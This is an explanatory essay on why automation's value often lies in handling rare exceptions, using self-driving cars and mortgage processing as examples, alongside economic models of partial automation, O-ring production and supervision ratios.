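# When the value of automation lies in the rare, messy cases, and how engineers try to avoid it

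## The claim that most of the value comes from the last few percent

Under partial automation, a machine does part of a job and a person stays responsible for the rest. Examples include cruise control and software that checks most of a loan application and leaves the remainder to a clerk. Under full automation, the job needs no person while it is under way. A machine that handles 90 percent of a job can deliver far less than 90 percent of the benefit of full automation, because whoever covers the other 10 percent may have to stand by the whole time.

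The value of automating only part of the work depends largely on how the difficult parts are spread across cases. An exception is a case, or part of a case, that the machine cannot handle correctly by itself. A clean case has no exceptions, so the machine can finish it alone. John Wentworth, a researcher who had earlier worked at a mortgage start-up, argued in "Value of the Long Tail", a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, that in many fields most of the economic value of automation arrives only when the machine can also handle the exceptions.

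### A car and a mortgage

Wentworth considers a self-driving car that works 99 percent of the time, meaning that a human driver has to step in to prevent an accident on one trip in 100. He guesses that it would generate less than 10 percent, and perhaps less than 1 percent, of the value of a car that drives at least as well as a person on every trip. He gives no model or data to support these guesses, but he notes that a car that needed no driver would give every worker in the United States back about an hour each weekday, roughly the average round-trip commute. Emergency braking, parking aids and cruise control are worth something, but far less than that.

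The reasoning behind the claim is stronger than the numbers. If a car can handle 99 trips out of 100, nobody can tell at the start of a trip whether it will be the bad one, so a driver has to sit in the car for all 100. The driver also has to watch the road, since trouble may develop within seconds, and so can't read or sleep. The car therefore frees almost none of the time that made the idea attractive. If software could identify the hazardous trip before departure, the owner could drive that one and sleep through the rest.

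The mortgage start-up wanted to automate as much of loan approval as it could. Its staff estimated that software could handle at least 90 percent of approval conditions, weighted by how often each one comes up, and Wentworth says this was about right. People still had to work on most loans, because most had something odd about them. One borrower used a government-backed programme with its own paperwork, another had alimony or money from a side job, and a third had a roof repair in progress or an ex-spouse on the title. No single oddity was very common. But once a person had to open the file, the company could not give the applicant a substantive answer on the spot, and the automation lost most of its value.

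Software could handle 90 percent of the conditions and still finish only a minority of the loans, because each loan carries many conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that a loan has ten conditions, and that each has an independent 90 percent chance of being one the software can handle. The chance that the software can handle all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, so a person has to work on the other 65 percent of loans. With twenty conditions per loan, that share rises to 88 percent. Real oddities tend to occur together (a borrower with alimony is more likely than most to have an ex-spouse on the title), so the software can finish somewhat more loans than it could if the conditions were independent.

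A figure such as "90 percent automated" means little unless it specifies whether it counts steps or whole cases. In Wentworth's car, nearly every trip is free of complications, but nobody can identify the exceptional one in time. At the mortgage company, few loans were free of complications, but a late answer endangered nobody.

### How rare situations add up

Both examples involve a long tail, meaning many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. The name comes from frequency charts, where the rare kinds trail off to one side.

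A car might face 10,000 kinds of situation that it cannot handle, each arising once in 100,000 trips. Together they would produce 10,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.1 exceptions per trip, affecting about 10 percent of trips (slightly fewer, because some trips would contain more than one). Solving 1,000 of these kinds would take a lot of work but reduce the share of affected trips only to about 9 percent. Another car could have about the same failure rate with only ten kinds of problem, each occurring on one trip in 100, so the failure rate alone would not distinguish the two cars. Fixing nine of the second car's problems would reduce its failure rate to 1 percent.

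Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, published a version of this arithmetic for road testing in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). He assumed a vehicle that meets one unsafe surprise per million miles and is tested for a billion miles, by his estimate about 25 round trips on every road in the world. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, testers see every kind about ten times and with luck fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, testers see only 1 percent of them. Fixing that 1 percent reduces the rate from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million.

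There are so many kinds of rare case partly because ordinary things combine. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a self-driving car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns it round. Any serious developer's training data will contain people, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain this combination.

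Wentworth made a related point about the machine's own parts in a follow-up post, *What's Hard About Long Tails?*. He supposes that after engineers have fixed the easy faults, the rest arise when about six subsystems interact. With 100 subsystems, he counts 100 to the sixth power, or a trillion, places where a fault could occur. That count includes the same six subsystems in different orders. There are only about 1.2 billion distinct sets of six, but that is still too many to work through one at a time. He concludes that fixing problems as they come up will never push the failure rate close to zero.

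Readers of the post disputed this conclusion, and one objection seriously weakens it. The number of conceivable faults does not determine how likely they are. Most of the 1.2 billion combinations may never occur, and a reader pointed out that actual failures in imperfect cars look more mundane, such as software classifying a woman holding a bicycle as a woman riding one. The count shows that a long tail is possible, but engineers would need a system's failure records to tell whether it has one.

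Another reader pointed out that the big technology companies make a great deal of money from buggy software, which they repair as complaints come in. Wentworth agreed that their products are full of bugs but said they do not need high reliability. The reader then refined the claim to say that a product becomes valuable as its failure rate drops past some threshold. To illustrate, he imagined a product that captures 1 percent of its potential market at a failure rate of 0.1 percent, half the market at 0.01 percent, and 99 percent at 0.001 percent. The threshold varies by field, and in some fields ordinary testing and repair can reach it. This version seems better than simply saying that the value lies in the tail, because it allows for all the useful software that fails fairly often.

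Koopman's conclusion about repair was also more guarded than Wentworth's. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that a heavy tail of surprises *could* make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving vehicles and fixing the failures that turn up. He proposed that vehicles should also detect when a situation is unfamiliar, so that they can stay safe in it.

### Why a good demonstration misleads

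Wentworth thought the problem was far more common than most engineers expect. A commenter added that engineers do expect it once they have built something that has to deal with the public. The best-known account of learning this from experience comes from Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022.

In 2013 a friend at Google's self-driving project, now the company Waymo, took Karpathy for a half-hour ride on the streets and highways of Palo Alto, and nobody had to intervene. According to Electrek's *Tesla’s former head of AI warns against believing that self-driving is solved* (2025), Karpathy concluded that self-driving was imminent, and he told the story in a June 2025 talk to point out that engineers were still working on it twelve years later. The newsletter Latent Space recorded in its notes on the talk that his shorthand for a demonstration was "works.any()",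 a programming expression that is true if a single case succeeds, whereas a product has to succeed in practically all cases.

A perfect ride is weak evidence that a system is reliable. If one trip in ten contains an exception, a visitor has a 90 percent chance of a flawless trip and about a 35 percent chance of ten in a row. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one trip in 100 goes wrong, an engineer needs about 300 consecutive trips without a failure, and for one in 100,000, about 300,000 trips. Koopman similarly advised testing for three to ten times the interval between the mishaps one hopes to rule out.

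Standard measures of progress encourage the same mistake. An essay carried by the LessWrong Curated Podcast (2022) argued that self-driving cars had lagged behind other kinds of AI mainly because of benchmarks, which judge a model by its average performance. Failing on one input in a thousand barely changes an average, but that failure matters to a passenger.

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy called the work between a demonstration and a product a "march of nines". A system that works 90 percent of the time has its first nine, 99 percent is the second, and 99.9 percent is the third. He said that each nine takes the same amount of work, and that his team at Tesla got through two or three in about five years.

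His rule of thumb has a simple justification, at least in a favourable case. Suppose engineers perfectly fix each of the 10,000 kinds of exception in the earlier car example the first time a car meets it. After T trips, the chance that a given kind has not yet turned up is about e^(−T/100,000). Each additional nine therefore takes the same amount of driving, with about 230,000 trips needed to cut the share of affected trips from 10 percent to 1 percent, and as many again to reach 0.1 percent.

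The assumption that all kinds of exception are equally rare is favourable. Suppose instead that half of the exceptions come from 5 million kinds that each occur once in 100 million trips. The first 230,000 trips then bring the rate down to about 5.5 percent, and the next 230,000 only to about 5 percent. With such a tail, each extra nine of reliability takes much more work than the last, so Karpathy's claim that each takes the same amount of work is optimistic.

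Karpathy also limited the claim, telling Patel that the gap between demonstration and product is widest in jobs where the consequences of failure are too severe, and that many jobs are not like this. Patel objected that much of the time spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which now come ready-made in newer AI models, so other fields may move faster. Karpathy only partly agreed, since those models still have many gaps.

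Automated driving has improved considerably since Wentworth wrote. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports that the company's cars had travelled more than 220 million miles without a driver by the end of March 2026, with 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers had in the same areas. These are the company's own figures. They are evidence against any claim that the last few percent are out of reach, but they measure only crashes. They don't include cases where a car stops safely and waits for a person to help, and the number of those cases also affects the value of automation.

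Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the attempt to turn a driver-assistance system into a fully autonomous one a "false summit", as Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* reported. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai said that a single neural network running from sensors to steering could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale, and he defended using lidar, radar and detailed maps alongside cameras. Axios noted that Waymo has an interest in this view, because it sets a standard that newer rivals would struggle to meet, and that fast progress in AI could still prove the company wrong. Karpathy thinks Tesla's approach is more scalable.

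### Two ways round

Wentworth saw two main ways to get value from a machine that cannot handle everything. One is to tailor the environment by changing or restricting the surroundings or inputs so that exceptions become rare. A factory may deliver every part to a robot in the same position, and a lender may accept only salaried applicants buying ordinary houses. The other is one-to-many supervision, in which one person oversees several automated tasks at once and steps in where needed. If each machine needs help for 1 percent of its running time, one person could in principle look after dozens of them, so the labor cost per machine would be small.

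Wentworth thought most of the value is in the long tail only when neither tailoring the environment nor having one person oversee many tasks works. The world outside a factory is often hard to tailor, and a lender that refused every odd loan would have turned away most of the start-up's applicants. Wentworth thought this kind of failure was common and needed no explanation. He thought the failure of oversight was more often the deciding condition, and he gave two reasons why it might occur.

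One is reaction time. A person watching twenty cars cannot turn to the right one and prevent a collision in the second or two available. He put the mortgage company under this heading too, because it wanted to offer instant approval and could not do so if files waited in a queue, even though a day's wait does a loan file no harm. A lender willing to answer within a week could have gained more from the same software.

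The other reason is the time a person needs to understand a case before they can help with it. Approval conditions depend on one another. A lender may need document A or B or C, unless D applies, and may accept B only where E holds and A is missing. A clerk asked to settle one such point has to learn most of the file first, which was most of the work to begin with. Software that completes nine steps out of ten may therefore save the clerk very little time.

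Robotaxi companies have since partly solved the problem of reaction time. Their cars do most of the driving and contact a remote employee when the software has low confidence about a scene. This works if the car can wait safely until somebody responds. Karpathy told Patel that the companies had only moved the person out of sight, though he admitted that he had no inside knowledge of Waymo's operation. Koopman thinks general robotaxi service can't do without remote help at present, but he doubts that the cars call for it reliably, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations their training missed. He also notes that, once called, the assistant may need tens of seconds or longer to work out what has happened, just as a person needs time to understand the mortgage file.

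## Models of what partial automation is worth

Mortgage processing is a convenient example for working out how much labour a machine saves when it can do most, but not all, of a job. Suppose a clerk spends 60 minutes on each loan and costs the lender $22.50 an hour, and software takes over part of the work. The time saved depends on how the exceptions are distributed across loans, whether anyone can tell which loans contain them, and how long the clerk needs to understand a file. In jobs such as driving, it also depends on whether someone has to watch the machine. The four illustrations examine these factors one at a time, using invented numbers.

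### Illustration 1: spread

If each loan has 30 independent conditions and the software can handle each condition with probability p, the share of clean loans, in which it can handle every condition, is p^30. That share is 4 percent at p = 0.90, 74 percent at 0.99, and 97 percent at 0.999.

Most of the gain from better software therefore comes as p approaches 1. Raising p by a tenth of a percentage point adds about 0.14 points to the share of clean loans when p is 0.90, and about 3 points, roughly twenty times as much, when p is close to 1.

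The result depends heavily on the assumption that hard conditions occur independently of one another. If they all fall in the same tenth of loans, software that handles 90 percent of conditions leaves 90 percent of loans free of exceptions, and the lender benefits well before automation is nearly complete. Real offices fall somewhere between independence and this complete clustering. A lender can find out where it stands by counting the exceptions in each past loan.

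### Illustration 2: detection

Automation saves the clerk's time on a clean loan only if the clerk doesn't review the file. Suppose that a review takes 40 minutes and costs $15 in the clerk's time, and that approving a loan with a hidden exception costs the lender $2,000 on average. A review is then worth its cost if the chance of a hidden exception is above 0.75 percent (15 ÷ 2,000). Below that threshold, the lender does better to let unflagged files through and absorb the occasional loss.

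This standard is demanding for a loan with 30 conditions. If the software does not indicate which loans it got wrong, it can fail on at most about one condition in 4,000. Software that handles 99.9 percent of conditions leaves an exception in 3 percent of loans, so the clerk should still read every file.

Software that flags its own exceptions can be much less accurate, because how many exceptions it flags then matters more than its accuracy. At 99 percent accuracy per condition, 26 percent of loans contain an exception, but the lender can skip reviewing the unflagged files if the flags catch about 98 percent of those loans.

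The threshold also depends on how much a hidden exception costs and how often the clerk notices one. If a hidden exception costs $2 million, the threshold drops to about one case in 133,000. If the clerk instead notices only half of the hidden exceptions, each review prevents half as much loss, and the threshold doubles from 0.75 to 1.5 percent.

### Illustration 3: context cost

Suppose the clerk spends 40 of the 60 minutes understanding the file and 20 settling its conditions. Software that settles 90 percent of the conditions saves 18 minutes, or 30 percent of the hour. Even software that settled every condition would save only a third of the hour if the clerk still had to understand the file.

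Combining this with the spread of exceptions gives a rough curve for the whole office. In the last column of the table, the software flags every exception correctly and the clerk opens only the flagged loans.

| Conditions the software handles | Clean loans | Labour saved if the clerk reads every file | Labour saved if the clerk reads only flagged files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost none | 17% | 17% |
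| 90% | 4% | 30% | 33% |
| 99% | 74% | 33% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 33% | 98% |

Automating 90 percent of conditions saves about a third of the labour. Going from 90 to 99.9 percent saves the other two-thirds, but only if the flags are good enough for the clerk to stop reading anything that isn't flagged. Without such flags, the extra accuracy saves almost nothing.

### Illustration 4: watching

A driver who must watch the road for the whole trip saves no labour, whether the car steers itself for 90 percent of the miles or 99.99 percent. The clerk has to learn the context of a case only after an exception turns up, whereas the driver has to watch the road beforehand in case one does. A car that could guarantee to drive itself for 40 minutes on a motorway would free the driver for that time, but it would need full automation on that stretch.

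### O-ring models

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993), a standard model in economics, describes production as a series of tasks, any of which can sharply reduce the value of the product if it goes wrong. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because one of its thousands of components, the O-rings, malfunctioned at the launch temperature.

In the model, expected output is k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB, where n is the number of tasks, k is capital, which has the usual diminishing returns, and B is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if nobody made a mistake. Each q is the share of its maximum value that the product keeps, on average, after a worker has done that task. A q of 0.95 may mean a 5 percent chance of ruining the product, or a guaranteed loss of 5 percent of its value. If 30 tasks have the same q, the q's multiply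 to q^30, the same expression that gives the share of clean loans.

Because the qualities multiply, improving one task is worth more when the others are already good. In a process with ten tasks, raising the quality of one from 0.90 to 1 adds about 4 percent of the product's maximum value if the other nine are at 0.90, and about 9 percent if they are at 0.99. Kremer used this to explain why firms match skilled workers with one another and why small differences in skill produce large differences in wages between countries.

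He also considered tasks done in sequence, where workers can catch a mistake before wasting more effort on the item. In his example, one of Rembrandt's assistants prepares the canvas, another paints most of a figure, and Rembrandt adds the face and hands only if the figure is acceptable. A mistake at the last stage destroys the most work. By the same reasoning, an odd loan costs the lender less if software detects it at the start of processing than at the end.

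The multiplication overstates the problem in jobs where a flawed result still has value. Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, argues that most real work is of the multiplying kind, citing cooks who follow only most of a recipe and programmers whose code only partly works. But Kremer's own examples include slightly flawed garments that sell at half price. A draft with a few errors may keep more than half its value for someone who planned to edit it anyway.

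The economist David Autor applied the idea to automation in 2015, in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes. He argued that when machines make some steps of a process cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb turned this into a formal model in *O-Ring Automation* (2026). In the model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply together. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the "focus" mechanism.

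In a small example, automating one of three tasks more than doubles the value of the work, even though the machine does the task no better than the worker did. The worker has six hours, and each hour spent on a task adds 0.3 to its quality, up to a maximum of 1. The value of the work is the product of the three qualities, so two hours on each task give 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22 of the maximum. If a machine takes over one task at quality 0.6, the worker has three hours for each of the other two, and the value rises to 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.49. If the machine also took a second task at the same quality, the value would fall to 0.36, because the worker can't raise the quality of the last task above 1.

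Partial automation is the most valuable arrangement in this example, even though the machine saves no labour. The worker still puts in six hours, and the benefit is a better product. Gans and Goldfarb also conclude that automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so a firm may have to adopt several machines together or none. They expect partial automation to raise labour income in some cases, because the remaining tasks are the bottlenecks.

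In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans applies this to a May 2026 remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if AI does 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can give more care to strategy, and clients may then want more of the service. But Gans adds that there might instead be less legal work and fewer lawyers doing it. The outcome depends partly on how much demand grows when the service gets cheaper and better.

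This account of the last 10 percent is more hopeful than Wentworth's, largely because the remaining tasks are of a different kind. Gans's lawyer knows in advance which tasks remain and can plan the day around them. The focus mechanism works only if automation frees time for other tasks, which it doesn't do for a driver who has to keep watching.

### Where the checks fall

The order of the work matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps that must all be completed. A person must check what the AI produces, but if the AI does several consecutive steps, the person checks only the last. A data scientist might have the AI fetch the data, run the analysis and draft the report, and then verify only the report. Demirer and colleagues assume that this takes the same effort as verifying a report that the AI only drafted.

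Checking thus takes a fixed amount of time for each unbroken run of AI steps, much as understanding a file does for each exceptional loan. Suppose a job has ten steps of ten minutes each, the AI can do five of them, and checking each run takes six minutes. If the five steps are consecutive, the person spends 50 minutes on the manual steps and six on checking, for a saving of 44 percent. If they alternate with manual steps, the AI still does half the job, but the five checks take 30 minutes and the saving falls to 20 percent.

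A long run of AI steps is also more likely to contain a mistake. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, all five succeed 77 percent of the time. If each failure means running the AI and checking again, the savings drop slightly, to about 42 percent for the consecutive steps and 18 percent for the scattered ones. The consecutive steps keep their advantage as long as the final check can catch the mistake. In the mortgage office, that would mean spotting an error about alimony in a finished approval, which may still require reading the file.

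In the model, the gains from better AI come in jumps. Improvements may change little while the firm keeps the same division of work, until a longer run of automated steps becomes worthwhile and several steps shift to the AI at once. A firm can even profit from giving the AI a step that a person does better, because this avoids breaking the run.

Demirer and colleagues tested some of this by combining ratings of which tasks AI could do with records of what people used Anthropic's Claude for. People used AI for consecutive steps far more often than would happen by chance. A similar step was more likely to be done with AI in workflows where the steps next to it were too. Where the suitable steps were more scattered, people used AI for a smaller share of the work, even after the researchers controlled for the number of suitable steps. The researchers had a language model order the tasks in one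 of their two datasets, but the results also held in business processes that practitioners had ordered. These correlations in AI use fit the model but don't measure how much labour anyone saved.

### The rising cost of accuracy

Where a firm should stop also depends on what better automation costs. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, treat accuracy as something a firm buys. The firm chooses how accurate its AI system should be, pays for that system, and pays people to do whatever remains. Its total cost for a task is

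[δ(1 − r(a)) + (1 − δ)] × wτY + κ(a, Y).

Without AI, the wage bill for a quantity of work Y is wτY. AI could in principle do a share δ of the task, and a system of accuracy a takes over a fraction r(a) of that share from people. Building and running the system costs κ. Higher accuracy reduces the wage bill but raises κ. If κ rises steeply enough near maximum accuracy, the cheapest choice is an intermediate accuracy, with AI doing part of the work and people doing the rest.

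Li and colleagues measured how much further training it takes to improve software that classifies images. They trained an existing model under 80 combinations of the number of categories, the number of training images and the size of the model. Its loss, a score that penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability, fell along power laws with diminishing returns. With two categories, the part of the loss that depends on the number of training steps was inversely proportional to that number raised to the power 0.40. Cutting this part tenfold would therefore take about 316 times as many steps. Karpathy's rule of thumb is milder, with each extra nine of reliability taking the same amount of work.

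Li and colleagues estimate that moving to a larger system adds much more to the human time saved on a task with 500 categories than on one with two. The larger system uses four times the data, five times the training steps and a model twenty times the size, so its training takes about 100 times as much computation. This upgrade raises the saving from 80 percent to 91 percent on the two-category task, and from 35 percent to 75 percent on the 500-category task. Li and colleagues caution that the fitted curve describes the range they tested and may not hold far outside it.

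### From accuracy to hours saved

The step from accuracy to labour is the most original part of the model and the most open to dispute. Li and colleagues measure how hard a task is by its entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For a choice among n equally likely answers it equals the natural logarithm of n. The AI reduces the uncertainty and a person resolves what is left, down to the level of error that the job normally tolerates. The share of human time saved is

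r = (H_task − H_AI) ÷ (H_task − H_req),

where H_task is the uncertainty at the start, H_AI is what remains after the AI has done its part, and H_req is what remains when a competent worker has finished. Once the AI reaches H_req by itself, r equals 1, and Li and colleagues count the work as fully automated.

Suppose a biologist has to identify an animal as one of 500 equally likely species, and the AI narrows the choice to five equally likely ones. If the job tolerates almost no error, the formula gives a time saving of (ln 500 − ln 5) ÷ ln 500, or 74 percent. The AI has ruled out 99 percent of the species but saved only 74 percent of the time, so the formula does allow for some difficulty at the end. Under the formula, though, any reduction in uncertainty still saves some time.

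In support, Li and colleagues cite experiments by Hick and by Hyman in the early 1950s, which found that people's reaction times in choice tasks rise in proportion to entropy. They also cite later work on reading times and on decisions between two options. These studies are decent evidence about a person facing a fresh choice, but weak evidence about a clerk who takes over a half-finished loan, because the clerk spends much of the time finding out what the choice is.

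The model also requires an estimate of how accurate workers are now. In late 2023, Li and colleagues surveyed 3,778 people through Prolific, an online service that recruits survey participants. They call the respondents domain experts, but required two years of work experience and familiarity with a relevant occupation. Respondents estimated how often workers make mistakes at a given task, and how often someone guessing blindfolded would. Each task received at least five answers, and about ten on average. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to estimate how many separate visual judgements each task involved and how many categories each judgement had, and five researchers reviewed its output.

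The survey answers determine the accuracy at which full automation begins, which is where the cost curve is steepest. Ten people's impressions of an error rate seem like weak evidence for that number. If workers actually make one mistake in 100 where respondents guessed one in 20, the model would set the threshold for full automation too low and underestimate its cost.

### What the model found for computer vision

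Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations in the United States. If each firm has to build its own system, automation is worth paying for in only 10.8 percent of the work computer vision could technically do, measured by wages. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation for 2.4. It is cheapest to leave the other 89.2 percent to people. More than 99.99 percent of firms would automate nothing, since most firms are small and can't spread the cost of development over enough work.

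The result reverses when many firms share one system. The share worth automating rises to 96.7 percent if a supplier serves a whole industry group, and to 99.6 percent if one supplier serves the entire economy. Full automation makes up 95.8 percentage points of the economy-wide figure, which Li and colleagues describe as an upper bound.

Li and colleagues' main conclusion that partial automation is often the cheapest outcome in the long run therefore holds only at some scales. Within a single firm, little automation pays, and most of what does is partial. With one supplier for the whole economy, partial automation falls to about 4 percent of the wages in question. Many firms already rent AI from a few large suppliers, so the single-firm result may be a poor guide to the long run, but Li and colleagues note that specialised services for particular industries are generally not available yet.

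In these results, "full automation" also covers only the visual part of a task, and a person may still do the rest. When a light-truck driver inspects a vehicle, a camera might replace the looking, but someone still has to listen to the engine and feel the tyres. Even with one supplier for everyone, the savings come to less than 4 percent of all US labour compensation.

### When human time falls smoothly

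In Li and colleagues' model, each gain in accuracy reduces the work people have to do. This is true of some jobs, but not of those described in the illustrations of detection, context cost and watching.

The smooth version fits work made up of small, separate judgements that a person can pick up without preparation. Screening airport baggage images is a good candidate. Each bag has little to do with the next, the screener can take in a picture quickly, and by Li and colleagues' estimates most of these tasks involve only a few judgements with ten or fewer categories. The biologist's shortlist of five species may work too, if comparing a photograph with five options takes less time than identifying the species unaided.

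This assumption fails in the mortgage office because the clerk still has to read the files for context. As automation improves, the time saved rises to about a third of the hour, then stays there until the clerk can leave whole files unread. A firm can sensibly either buy a cheap tool and stop there, or pay for enough reliability to take the clerk out of most files. Anything in between would cost more than the cheap tool and save little extra time. Partial automation may still be the cheapest choice, but it saves much less than the formula would predict.

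Li and colleagues find that where partial automation pays at the level of an industry group, the systems take over 93 percent of the visual work on average. The firm saves nearly all of the labor if people can do the remaining 7 percent in 7 percent of the time, but very little if they first have to study the image as they would have without the AI.

In driving, a firm that wants to save a driver's wages gains nothing by paying for intermediate accuracy, because the car still needs someone at the wheel. The firm should either keep the driver and buy no automation for that purpose, or pay for a car that needs no driver.

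Some jobs can avoid this problem if the AI can detect which cases it is unsure about. According to Li and colleagues, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that the best policy in classification tasks is to let the AI decide the cases it is confident about and send the uncertain ones to people. People then work fewer hours as the number of uncertain cases falls, so savings can be large well before the AI is good at everything. The policy relies on the AI being right when it is confident, but Koopman warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. How much overconfidence a firm can tolerate depends on the loss from a confident mistake.

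### Where the value lies and where a firm should stop

Wentworth disagrees with Li and colleagues less than it seems, because they address different questions. Wentworth asked how much of the total benefit comes with the last few percent of automation. Li and colleagues ask when a firm should stop automating, which also depends on how much those last few percent cost.

Suppose the mortgage office handles 100,000 loans a year, for a wage bill of $2.25 million. Software that handles 90 percent of conditions costs $200,000 a year and, if it perfectly flags the ones it can't handle, saves about $740,000 in wages, a net gain of $540,000. Software that handles 99.9 percent saves $2.2 million but costs $3 million. The lender should buy the cheaper software, even though it captures only a third of the possible saving. In this case, Wentworth would be right that most of the value lies in the rare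 conditions, and Li and colleagues would still be right that partial automation is the better purchase.

If ten such lenders share the cost of the better software, each pays $300,000 and comes out about $1.9 million ahead, so stopping at 90 percent would be an expensive mistake. The benefit curve is the same as before, but each lender pays less for the software.

Li and colleagues also count only the wages saved on a fixed amount of work. They leave out the value of new products and better service, which includes much of what Wentworth had in mind, such as a commuter's free hour or an applicant's immediate answer. These benefits arrive mainly with full automation, so including them would make stopping early less attractive.

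By contrast, Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026) argue in *No Last Mile* that the work of handling exceptions never ends, because standards change and new kinds of case keep appearing. In their model, an AI system's capability decays at a constant rate, and people have to keep restoring it by checking outputs, handling exceptions and updating procedures. This work therefore always takes some share of labour, and the share is larger when decay is faster. Their long-run figure of 5 to 7 percent comes from calibrating the model, not from measurement. The conclusion also follows almost directly from the assumption that only human labour can restore capability. If AI systems learned to do some of their own upkeep, the share could fall.

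Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, derive conditions under which an economy ends up partially automated and others under which it becomes fully automated. Even in the fully automated case, the last stage of automation is slow, because the share of tasks that people do declines as a power of time. If the exponent were minus one, a share of 10 percent after ten years would still be 5 percent after twenty and 2.5 percent after forty.

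## Models of one person supervising many tasks

The labour saved by having one person supervise many machines depends on the supervision ratio, the number of machines per supervisor on duty. Researchers in robotics, economics and queueing theory have produced formulas for this ratio that differ mainly in which factors are missing from them.

### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define fan-out as the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again. Then

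fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1.

A robot that runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention has a fan-out of ten. While the operator attends to one robot, the other nine keep running.

A longer neglect time doesn't always mean that more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an operator can ignore a slower robot for longer, but only because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots, since the operator has to choose which one to help and then work out what has happened to it. They think this second step, context switching, probably limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are.

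Suppose a robot runs for 20 minutes and then needs one minute of attention. The simple formula gives a fan-out of 21. If each robot in the team adds six seconds to every interaction, fan-out falls to about 11. Doubling the neglect time to 40 minutes then raises it only to 16, instead of the 41 that the simple formula gives.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that a machine spends waiting for attention:

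fan-out = (neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time)) + 1.

A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another machine or has not noticed the problem. If a robot that can work alone for nine minutes waits two minutes for its one minute of attention, its fan-out drops from ten to four. Cummings and Mitchell count the time the operator needs to regain an understanding of the situation as part of interaction time, and could not measure it separately.

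In an experiment to measure how much waiting matters, 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones with one of four levels of computer support. Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 percent in the busier of two scenarios. The drop was smallest with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Problems the operator had not noticed caused 63 percent of the waiting in the easier scenario and 72 percent in the busier one. These percentages are rough because only three people used each level of support.

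The formula treats both kinds of waiting alike, which seems to overstate the loss from queues. While a robot queues, the operator works on another, so the queue wastes no labour. An operator with 12 of the nine-minute robots, each waiting two minutes per cycle, keeps nine running on average, the same as with ten robots and no waiting. An unnoticed problem, however, can leave both the robot and the operator idle.

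### Span of control

Economists have studied the same problem in firms, where the supervisor is a manager. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) models workers who handle the common problems and pass the exceptions to specialists. *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2005) derives team size from the manager's time. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) lets AI agents replace the workers.

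Take as the unit of time what a person would need to do one whole case. Each of n machines takes one case per unit of time, solves a share z of its cases and refers the rest, and each referral takes h units of the supervisor's time. The supervisor is fully occupied when n × (1 − z) × h = 1, so the span of control is

n = 1 ÷ (h(1 − z)).

If the machines solve 90 percent of cases and a referral takes half as long as a whole case, one person can supervise 20 machines, which cuts the labour per case by 95 percent. Machines that solve 99 percent of cases would let one person supervise 200, but would save only another 4.5 percentage points. Most of the saving comes long before the last few percent of cases are automated, which fits the exception Wentworth made for jobs where one person can oversee many tasks.

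If the effort of picking up context raises h to 5, automating the same 90 percent of cases gives a span of only 2 and saves half the labour. Automating 99 percent saves another 45 percentage points, so nearly half of the possible saving depends on the rarest tenth of cases.

An h of 5 is outside the original model. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg assume that h is below 1, because someone who takes longer to help with a job than to do it is better off working alone. A clerk with a muddled file can also discard the software's work and start again, which usually keeps h from rising far above 1. But starting again may be impossible if a program has altered hundreds of customer records before stopping and someone has to trace and undo the changes.

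In the mortgage office, when software handles 90 percent of conditions, h is about 0.7 and z is only 0.04, because z is measured over whole loans rather than individual conditions. This gives a span of about 1.5.

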